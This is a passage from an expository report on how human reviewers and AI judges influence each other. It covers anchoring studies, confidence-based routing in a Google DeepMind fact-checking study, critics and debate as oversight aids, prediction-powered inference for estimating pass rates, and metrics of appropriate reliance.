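Both *DOCUEVAL* and *WhoSaidIt* hide the AI's verdict until the person has given their own. Researchers call this kind of procedure *cognitive forcing* because it makes people think a case through before they can rely on the AI.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, ran two experiments on whether it matters if people see the AI's verdict before or after giving their own. The design imitates RisCanvi, a system that rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials change only about 3% of its ratings. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each read three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Each case had seven witness statements that pointed to the same verdict. A fictitious AI rated the first two cases correctly and the third incorrectly.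 Half the participants confirmed or changed the AI's rating before giving their own, and the other half gave their own first.

In the last case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 66% of the people who judged before seeing it were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. The people who judged first were then shown the rating and had to confirm or change their answers, and their accuracy fell to 43%. That was not reliably better than the AI-first group's 34% at the same step.

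Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's mistake. The others who got the case wrong at that step settled on "medium", so the bad advice mainly made people less sure of something they could see for themselves.

The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and clearer evidence. When the AI was wrong about an innocent defendant, people who had not yet seen its rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for people who had seen it. Once both groups had seen the AI's ratings, about 30% of each group got all three misleading cases right. Correct advice helped people in the first experiment but made no measurable difference in the second.

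So people's independent verdicts were better when the AI was wrong, but they often didn't stick to them. Agudo and colleagues cite two studies with more encouraging results. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and were most accurate when they made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's. In a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, people who chose an answer first did better when the AI was wrong.

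In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), 34 company staff answered questions about workplace policies with the help of AI drafts that were wrong half the time. Writing an answer before seeing the AI's draft did not significantly reduce the damage from wrong drafts, but only about a third of the staff used that procedure, so the study could easily have missed an effect. Some participants combined the AI's text with their own even when the two conflicted. One answer told a customer to use the corporate credit card for a personal hotel stay, and then to use a personal card.

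Recording a reviewer's verdict before they see the AI's can protect the agency even if it doesn't protect the reviewer from the AI's influence, because the agency has a record of what the reviewer first thought. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and another person or a committee settle disagreements. The reviewer's original verdict then counts even if they changed their mind after seeing the AI's.

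### What a first verdict costs

Answering before seeing the AI's verdict takes effort, and one of Ashktorab and colleagues' participants complained that "it's always easier to edit someone's work than to start from scratch". The extra time may be modest. In a diagnostic trial with 70 doctors, reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), doctors averaged 688 seconds per case when they answered before consulting the AI and 631 seconds when they consulted it first. That difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded doctors who hadn't followed the instructions.

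Under-reliance is probably the bigger problem when people judge before seeing the AI's verdict, because they may defend their own verdict against good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds that a participant would adopt the AI's different answer by about 42%, even after controlling for whether the person and the AI were right. The study had only 27 participants, but *First Impressions* (2026) reports something similar for AI summaries of customer reviews. The summaries most influenced people who saw them first, and often changed nothing for people who had already read the reviews.

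Doctors can also stick with a wrong diagnosis after an AI shows them the right one. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) had 53 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, record their diagnoses before seeing GPT-5's. In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Only 1 of the 69 responses that were right at first became wrong after bad advice, but the 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so this figure may understate how often bad advice misleads doctors.

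Before they saw any advice, doctors in the AI group were right 25% of the time, compared with 37% for doctors who never got advice. The AI group had somewhat less experience, which may explain the gap. But people who know that help is coming may also put less work into a first verdict, and a careless first verdict does little to protect them against anchoring.

### AI judges anchor too

AI judges are also influenced by verdicts they have seen, so an agency may not solve the problem by having the AI check the person's verdict instead. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, in 192,000 separate requests. Some prompts contained a note that the text was a revision and that an earlier version had scored below 4. The researchers picked that earlier score at random.

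Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while one small Llama model showed no reliable change. With a pass mark of 4, Claude's pass rate dropped by 22 percentage points. The note also gave the attempt number, so some of the fall may come from the information that the text had already failed rather than from the score in the note.

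Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on business messages that people had sorted into three categories. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these when it judged them without the old label, but only 11% when it saw that label. The researchers also gave GPT-4.1 a false earlier label for 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1 labelled 167 of these correctly without the false label, but switched to the false label on 17 of those 167 when it was shown.

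Telling the model to ignore earlier verdicts only partly worked. On messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, a false earlier label no longer lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy. On mislabelled messages, GPT-4.1 corrected 23% when it saw the old label, compared with 30% when it did not. The researchers tested the warning with numerical scores on only one text, and it did not reduce the drop. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the drop larger. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports a similar result for labels giving a text's source. Its judges compared two summaries by the same model, one of which carried a false label, and the labels shifted their verdicts more when they had to reason in structured steps.

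The same thing happened with the doctors' answers in Everett and colleagues' trial. Their AI had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view, but in a sample of cases where it could see the doctor's three diagnoses, its list included all three 48% of the time. When the AI went first, its list matched all three of a doctor's independent diagnoses in only 3% of cases. A doctor who took the AI's agreement as confirmation would often have been seeing their own answer repeated.

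This problem is easier to fix in an AI than in a person. A reviewer can't forget a score they have seen, but an agency can leave the reviewer's verdict out of the AI's prompt and compare the two verdicts afterwards.

### When it is right to follow the AI

If the AI is the better rater, anchoring on its verdict should improve the result on average, and it sometimes does. In a study by Everett and colleagues, doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when they saw the AI's view after answering, and 85% when they saw it first. The overall difference between the two orders could be chance, but doctors who saw the AI's view first scored 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. In a study by Bentegeac and colleagues, doctors gave a correct diagnosis 58% of the time with GPT-5's help and 37% without it. GPT-5 alone was correct 77% of the time, so the doctors would have done better if they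 had deferred to it more.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) provides an even stronger case for deference. When people overrode the AI, they introduced errors more than twice as often as they fixed them. The way the advice was presented affected how often people followed it, but did little to help them tell good advice from bad. The published figures imply that people were right in about 62% of decisions with the presentation they followed least and 67% with the one they followed most. The AI alone was right in about 75%.

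Experts can also give an AI too little weight. According to the report on the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI outperformed most of them at reading chest X-rays. On average, though, the AI's help did not improve the radiologists' accuracy.

This is a good reply to the complaint that people anchor on AI, but it depends on knowing that the AI is better. An agency that tests this against the judgements of reviewers who saw the AI's verdicts is reasoning in a circle. The reviewers follow the AI, which raises its measured accuracy, and that seems to justify following it. The agency needs reference labels produced without the AI.

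An average can also hide a weakness. Fox and colleagues' AI judges were good at noticing added errors but close to chance at noticing omissions. Reviewers who moved towards such a judge's verdicts might do better overall and still pass more answers that leave out the deadline.

### Telling learning from deference

When a reviewer changes a pass to a fail after seeing the AI's verdict, they may have noticed a flaw in the answer, such as a missing deadline, or may just have trusted the AI. The final judgement is the same either way, but the difference matters when the AI is wrong, because a reviewer who checks the answer might notice the AI's mistake.

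To tell whether people weigh the AI's advice or merely defer to it, researchers need each person's verdict before and after the advice, and a reference label that the AI didn't influence. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, researchers can't measure reliance from cases where the first verdict already matches the AI's. When the two disagree, someone who weighs the advice should switch more often if the AI is right than if it is wrong, while someone who merely defers will switch about as often either way. Since a good AI is seldom wrong, researchers may have to plant errors to get enough cases of bad advice, as Agudo and colleagues and Beck and colleagues did.

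By this standard, Schroeder and colleagues' result could reflect learning or deference, because different people worked with and without suggestions and there was no independent answer key. The result in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* looks more like deference, since the rates at which people followed good and bad advice rose together. The doctors in Bentegeac and colleagues' trial seem to have been selective about which advice they followed, although the published figures don't show how often they received bad advice when their own answer was right.

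Reviewers who switch their verdicts selectively may still not be learning, because they may recognise a good objection when the AI raises it but never think of it unprompted. Giving them new cases later without the AI would test this. An agency could hide the AI's verdict on a random share of answers and check whether its reviewers now catch missing deadlines that they used to overlook. It could also ask reviewers who change their verdict what in the answer convinced them. A colleague can check a reason such as "it doesn't say when to apply", whereas "the AI gave it a two" would suggest deference.

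## How should cases be divided between human and AI raters?

Reviewers who see an AI judge's verdicts tend to shift their own judgements towards them, so it may be better for people to judge only the cases the AI is unsure about. This confidence-based routing is more accurate than using the AI alone when people are more accurate than the AI on those cases.

### When routing pays

Suppose the agency sends a share s of its chatbot's answers to people and accepts the AI judge's verdict on the rest. Let b be the AI's accuracy on the answers it keeps, let a be its accuracy on the answers sent to people, and let h be the people's accuracy on those answers. The AI alone would be right on (1 − s)b + sa of all answers, compared with (1 − s)b + sh with routing. The gain from routing is therefore s(h − a), the share of answers sent to people times the difference between human and AI accuracy on those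 answers.

The formula doesn't include people's accuracy on the cases that aren't routed to them, so people who are worse raters overall can still improve the result. But the AI must be wrong more often when its confidence is low. Otherwise the routed cases are in effect a random sample, and people who are worse overall will be worse on those too. People must also not share the AI's errors. If the cases that are hard for the AI are just as hard for people, h falls along with a, and routing those cases to people doesn't improve the result.

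### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The raters judged whether each sentence was factually accurate. The reference label for each sentence was the majority verdict of three people trained in fact-checking.

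The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They defined the AI's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict, so it ranged from 0.5 to 1. This confidence was fairly well calibrated, meaning it roughly matched how often the AI was right.

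The researchers also had 475 crowdworkers judge the sentences without AI help, with five or six ratings per sentence on average. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time according to the main analysis, or 84.7% according to an appendix. The AI was right more often, at 87.7%.

On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, however, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the crowd's majority 71.3%. Routing these sentences to people therefore got about 30 more of them right. Across all 1,918 sentences, that raised accuracy by 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%, the figure that Jain and colleagues report.

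Both conditions held. The AI's accuracy was 27 points lower on the 280 hard sentences than on the full set, while the crowd's was only 9 points lower. The formula predicts that accuracy would have dropped by about a point if the researchers had instead sent people 280 randomly chosen sentences.

In the same figures, only about 111 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were among the 280 routed sentences. The other 125 were on sentences where the AI was confident and no person would have looked. Even perfect human raters on the 280 would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%. This could be a serious problem for the agency, because an AI judge that fails to notice a missing deadline will probably pass the answer with high confidence. Fox and colleagues' judges often failed to notice omissions.

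Sending too many cases to people can reduce the benefit of routing. Routing still beat the AI alone at thresholds up to about 0.74, but the gain was largest near 0.62 because the AI was the better rater on many of the sentences just above that. Routing should stop when people no longer beat the AI on the next cases they would receive, even if they still beat it on average across all the cases they have been sent.

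Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the measured gain is probably slightly too high. A range of thresholds produced a gain, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. An agency should still set its threshold on one batch of answers and measure the benefit on another.

### What to show people who get the hard cases

The researchers then tried giving people the AI's fact-checks for the sentences it had been unsure about. The AI was worse than the crowd on those sentences, but its fact-checks included quotations from sources as well as verdicts, and a quotation from a good source can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

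The study compared ten groups of about 72 crowdworkers each, with nobody in more than one group. One group worked without help. Another saw the AI's search results, and another saw the search results and the quotations the AI had selected as "evidence". Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw a debate in which one AI fact-check argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was not.

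The table gives the accuracy of individual ratings on the 280 hard sentences for five of the ten groups.

| What raters saw | All hard sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
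| Debate | 64.9% | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Jain and colleagues don't publish the 45% figure, but it follows from the other figures in its row. They give the unassisted group's accuracy as 69.3% in one place, though the lower figure fits the rest of their data better.

Search results with evidence were the only form of help that reliably improved people's accuracy overall. The AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right but lowered it by about 16 points when the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong on 40% of these sentences, so most of the benefit disappeared. Evidence raised accuracy less when the AI was right, but it did no harm when the AI was wrong.

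This is probably because quotations leave people to reach their own conclusion. When the AI is unsure, its conclusion is the part of its work most likely to be wrong, and a verdict backed by fluent reasoning strongly sways people's judgement. Everyone who got help had read that it could be misleading, but this warning didn't prevent over-reliance. Offering to double the pay of people who were right at least 80% of the time didn't reduce it either. Raters also took longer per sentence with every form of help.

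The debate avoided over-reliance, but it didn't help when the AI's verdict was right. Raters may have ignored the debate because it was twice as long as any other form of help. The AI also had no training in arguing for both sides.

For the final test of evidence, the researchers recruited 264 people, including some from earlier rounds, to get enough ratings for majority votes. Individual ratings on the hard sentences were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 84.5%. The gain over AI alone is now 0.146 × (84.5 − 60.5), or 3.5 points, which raises accuracy from 87.7% to 91.2%. Jain and colleagues report 91.3%, probably because of rounding. About 67 more sentences were rated correctly than with the AI alone. At about six ratings per sentence and 15 ratings an hour, that gain took more than 100 hours of paid work.

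### What happened as the raters improved

In a later wave of experiments, the researchers used the same pool of crowdworkers, many of whom now had practice at fact-checking. Individual ratings made without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first wave, and 74.1% of the time on the hard sentences, up from 67.3%.

With majority votes from unassisted people, routing again achieved higher overall accuracy than the AI (90.3% compared with 87.7%). Showing people evidence no longer made a reliable difference, with overall accuracy at 90.5%. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdicts and confidence, now reduced individual accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

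These results also make the 91.3% harder to interpret. It was 3.6 points better than the AI alone, but practised people without any AI help achieved 2.6 of those points in the later wave. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement that seemed to come from the evidence may have come from practice.

They call complementarity "a moving target", and it also changes when the AI does. Their AI rater stayed the same, while a real agency would probably replace its AI rater every few months. The later wave's majority votes were right on about 78% of the hard sentences, so a newer AI that reached 78% on them would eliminate the gain. An agency that uses routing has to keep measuring the accuracy of both people and AI on the routed cases, and should expect the best threshold to change.

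### Critics and debates

AI can also help raters by pointing out possible faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to criticise code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, and CriticGPT caught more of them than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also invented bugs, but reviewers who edited its critiques caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

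McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a human rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters working without critiques marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers by a similar amount. Much of that difference may come from real faults that the first rater missed. But selection and anchoring probably contributed too, because the 24% figure covers only answers the AI had flagged, and the second raters had read its criticism.

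*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps weaker models judge stronger models' answers to coding and logic problems. For three of five pairs of models, adding a critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over a judge that heard only the answer's author defend it. For the other two pairs, it made no difference. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and only if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. It is plausible that the same conditions apply to human reviewers, but this is a guess, because all the judges were AI models and there were only five pairs.

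The advice can also come with sources. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with US courts on rulings against defendants who never respond to a lawsuit. Their AI assistant checks each case against a list of legal requirements and makes recommendations with citations. On requirements that require extensive document searches, it reduced reviewers' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34%. Unlike the assistance in the DeepMind study, which provided evidence alone, this assistant also recommends an answer. Doing so may be less risky here because the assistant works on all cases, not just the ones hardest for it, and because reviewers can look up the cited page.

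Debate is a more elaborate form of criticism. In the version that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments, in which debate helped when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge but was much less reliable when everyone had the same information.

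Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life. About half the participants started with a false belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Debate therefore corrected some mistaken beliefs, but guessing would have given 50%, and an agency could not rely on 57.6% accuracy.

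Combining several people's judgements worked better. When each person read the debate and the group's verdict was a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with each other afterwards brought no further gain. Of everyone who judged a debate on the question they had just answered, 61.3% were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. An agency could therefore also route cases by human confidence, sending a case to a second reviewer when the first is unsure.

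AI judges gained less from debate. It improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but made no reliable difference for most models. The accuracy of one small open-weight model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. An agency that plans to replace human debate judges with AI can't assume that results from people will apply.

Another option is to let the AI advisers change their answers. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) take questions on which two AI advisers disagree and have the advisers look for the "crux", the specific claim or step behind the disagreement. Each adviser can then keep its answer or adopt the other's. Weaker AI judges that read these discussions were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. When the advisers agree, the judge usually accepts their answer, so accuracy is roughly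 the chance that they agree on the right answer plus the chance that they still disagree and the judge picks the right one.

This reduces the judge's work, but it leaves little protection if both advisers agree on the same wrong answer, which is a considerable risk given how many errors Kohli's nine judges shared. The method also assumes that the advisers are honest. For a human reviewer, the crux may be the most useful part, because "does this scheme have a deadline?" is easier to check than two long arguments about whether an answer is good.

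### Correcting the AI's average

Sometimes the agency only wants to know what share of its chatbot's answers are acceptable and doesn't need the right verdict on each one. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to correct the average of a much larger set of AI verdicts.

Suppose the AI judge passes 82% of 10,000 answers. The agency draws another 400 at random from the same source, which both the AI and human reviewers rate, the reviewers without seeing the AI's verdicts. The AI passes 36 answers that the reviewers fail, and fails 8 that they pass. It therefore passes 28 more answers than the reviewers do, which is 7% of the 400. Subtracting 7 points from 82% gives an estimated pass rate of 75%.

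Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the margin of error for pass/fail verdicts. Let p be the AI's pass rate on the n answers that only the AI rated. In the sample of m answers that people also rated, let d be the AI's net excess of passes and D the share on which the AI and the reviewers disagree. The variance of the estimate is

p(1 − p)/n + (D − d²)/m.

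The variance here is (0.82 × 0.18)/10,000 + (0.11 − 0.0049)/400, or about 0.00028. Its square root, 0.0167, times 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about plus or minus 3.3 points. Running the AI on another 10,000 answers would hardly narrow that margin, because nearly all of the variance comes from the second term, which shrinks with more human labels.

The agency could also ignore the AI and use only the human sample. The reviewers passed 304 of the 400 answers, which gives an estimate of 76%, plus or minus 4.2 points. This is a point higher than the prediction-powered estimate because the random sample happened to be slightly easy. The AI passed 83% of the sample but 82% of the larger set, and prediction-powered inference adjusts for that difference. To get the margin down to 3.3 points using only human labels, the agency would need about 660 of them. The AI's 10,000 verdicts therefore reduce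 the number of human labels needed by about 260, a real saving but perhaps less than one would expect.

A poor AI judge can make the estimate worse. If the AI and the reviewers disagreed on 100 of the 400 answers, 50 in each direction, the margin would be about 5 points, wider than with the human labels alone. A refined version called PPI++ reduces this risk by adjusting the weight given to the AI. Its estimate is the human pass rate plus λ times the amount by which the AI's pass rate on the large set exceeds its pass rate on the sample. The AI has no influence when λ is 0, and the result is the ordinary corrected estimate when λ is 1. In the agency's example, the best value of λ is about 0.74, which gives 75.3%, plus or minus about 3.1 points.

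An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the AI's separate error rates on good and bad answers. In the example, the AI passes 296 of the 304 good answers but fails only 60 of the 96 bad ones. The estimate is 74.3%, plus or minus about 4.8 points, which is less precise than the estimate from the human sample alone. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

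This method can fail when there are very few human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software tool called evalstats, cites work by Eyre and Madras in which the method sometimes did worse than ordinary statistics in such cases. The tool won't report results from an AI judge unless there are at least 15 human labels. Fifteen is a bare minimum, and an agency that wants a margin of error of a few points needs hundreds.

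The human sample also has to be random. Cases that the agency routed to people because the AI was unsure don't qualify, since the AI's errors on them differ from its errors on other cases. Some kinds of selective sampling can be corrected for, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to rankings of AI models in which earlier results determine which models people compare next. But for most agencies it is simpler to set aside a random sample that includes answers on which the AI was confident, which would also catch some of the confident errors that routing misses.

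Reviewers must also rate the sample without seeing the AI's ratings. Otherwise, anchoring would reduce the 36 and 8 disagreements and the correction with them, so the margin of error would narrow while the estimate got worse. Blind rating doesn't protect against reviewers' own mistakes, because the method treats their labels as correct.

Correcting the average also doesn't correct any individual verdict. In the example, a reviewer would change about 900 of the 10,000 verdicts from pass to fail and about 200 from fail to pass, but the agency doesn't know which ones. The corrected average is good enough for deciding whether to keep the chatbot, but it doesn't help a citizen who received one of the 900 answers that should have failed.

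### When an AI can take a rater's place

The alternative annotator test can help an agency decide whether to hand a whole task to the AI. Suppose three expert reviewers and the AI rate the same 100 answers. The test leaves out one reviewer, Ana, and checks for each answer whether the AI's rating or Ana's is closer to the other two reviewers' ratings. If the AI is closer on 9 answers, Ana on 12, and they tie on 79, the AI scores 88% and Ana 91%, because ties count for both.

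The AI is 3 points behind Ana. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* makes an allowance for the AI's lower cost, which is 20 points when the human raters are experts, 15 when they are skilled annotators and 10 when they are crowdworkers. The AI wins against Ana if a statistical test shows that its true deficit is smaller than the allowance. With 100 answers, it wins with a 20-point allowance but would narrowly miss with a 10-point one. The procedure repeats the test for the other two reviewers and adjusts for having run several tests. With three reviewers, the AI has to win against at least two to pass.

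An AI can therefore pass even if every expert it would replace is a somewhat better rater. That may be sensible for labelling tweets, but probably not for judging whether people receive correct advice about benefits. The agency should set the size of the allowance before it sees the results, by deciding how much accuracy is worth giving up to save money.

When the test's designers tried six models on ten datasets, at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompting. The results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour, but they did poorly on questions about shape, such as whether the lesion was symmetrical.

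The original test requires the same people to rate all the items, which is often impractical with crowdworkers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item, replaces one with the AI's, and measures how much agreement among the ratings changes. By default, the AI passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, after allowing for chance. If agreement among people is 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.4, so agreement can fall by up to 0.04. About 100 items are often enough.

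Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 47%. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so passing on one task is weak evidence that a model will pass on another. They also warn that an AI can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters, because the test compares it with a typical rater from the whole pool. They suggest running the test separately for each group when differences between groups matter.

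The skin-lesion results suggest running it separately for each criterion too. The agency might find that its AI judge can replace people in checking tone and reading level but not in checking for missing deadlines, and could divide the work that way. Even on the criteria the AI takes over, the agency may still need to route some cases to people, because an AI that rates better than people overall can rate worse than them on the cases it is unsure about, as DeepMind's did on its 280 sentences.

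## How can appropriate reliance be measured?

The agency needs to know how well reviewers use the AI judge's verdicts, whether they check every answer or only those the AI judge has low confidence in. The simplest method is to count how often reviewers accept correct verdicts and how often they accept incorrect ones.

Suppose a reviewer marks 200 of the chatbot's answers as pass or fail with the AI's help, and the agency has a trustworthy reference label for each one.

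| | Reviewer accepts the AI's verdict | Reviewer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (150 answers) | 138 | 12 |
| AI wrong (50 answers) | 32 | 18 |

The final verdict is right on 138 + 18 = 156 answers, or 78%. That figure alone shows little about how the reviewer used the AI. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented example. An AI is right 70% of the time, and people who can't tell its good advice from its bad accept half of it, so they are right 50% of the time. When the AI gives one kind of explanation, they accept only 30% of its advice, all of it correct. With another kind, they accept 90%, and the 10% they reject is all correct advice. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, although people become much better at recognising good advice in the first case and worse in the second.

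The agency's table suggests serious over-reliance, because the reviewer accepted 32 of the AI's 50 wrong verdicts. But the reviewer may have made some of those mistakes before seeing the AI's verdict, and the table can't show how many.

### Recording the first verdict

To find out, the agency can ask the reviewer for a verdict before and after showing the AI's. Suppose the reviewer's first verdict and the AI's are both right on 110 of 200 answers and both wrong on 20. Only the AI is right on 40, and only the reviewer on 30. The reviewer alone therefore scores 70% and the AI 75%. After seeing the AI's verdicts, the reviewer switches to the AI's on 28 of the 40 answers where only the AI was right, and keeps their own on 18 of the 30 where only the reviewer was right.

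So the reviewer switched from a correct verdict to the AI's wrong one only 12 times. On the other 20 wrong verdicts that the reviewer accepted, the two had made the same mistake independently. The AI also helped less than the first table suggests, because the reviewer had already agreed with 110 of the 138 right verdicts.

Researchers disagree about which of these cases to count. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three views. Ten experiments used the traditional view, which is based only on the AI's verdict and the final one. Another ten used the appropriateness view, which counts only cases where exactly one party was right at first. The remaining two used the dominance view, which classifies every case by how the AI might have influenced the person and whether the result was good.

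| First verdict | AI's verdict | Final verdict | Answers | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 110 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 28 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
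| Right | Wrong | Right | 18 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 12 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |

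In the dominance view, "beneficial over-reliance" means that the person deferred to the AI and was better off for it.

The appropriateness view fits the definition of appropriate reliance used so far, and it is the best of the three for finding out how the AI's advice affected the reviewer. The traditional view is still useful for judging the reviewer as a safeguard, because a citizen who receives one of the 32 bad verdicts is as badly off as if the AI had caused the reviewer's mistake.

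### Two ratios

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced the appropriateness view and measure it with two ratios.

- *Relative AI reliance* is the number of times a person switches from a wrong verdict to the AI's right one, divided by the number of cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Here it is 28/40, or 0.70.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the number of times a person keeps a right verdict against the AI's wrong one, divided by the number of cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Here it is 18/30, or 0.60.

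A reviewer who always followed the AI would score 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, with 75% accuracy. One who always ignored it would score 0 and 1, with 70% accuracy. A reviewer who scored 1 on both ratios would reach 90% accuracy. This is the highest possible for anyone who only chooses between their own verdict and the AI's, because both are wrong on the other 20 answers.

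Either ratio alone can mislead. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples gave higher relative AI reliance than explanations that pointed to features of the case. But people who saw examples had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong.

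A single combined score can hide this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode 40% of wrong advice without explanations and 38% with them, and the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. When an AI is right more often than it is wrong, people can raise a score like this just by following its advice more often.

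The two ratios also show whether people can tell good advice from bad. The reviewer in the example switches 70% of the time when only the AI is right and 40% of the time (1 minus 0.60) when only the reviewer is right, so the reviewer is somewhat selective. If the ratios added up to 1, the reviewer would be switching equally often in both cases, which would show no selectivity.

This matters for Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 199 crowdworkers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave a verdict, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. Half of them also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance was 0.30 without the highlights and 0.39 with them, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance hardly changed (0.72 without and 0.69 with).

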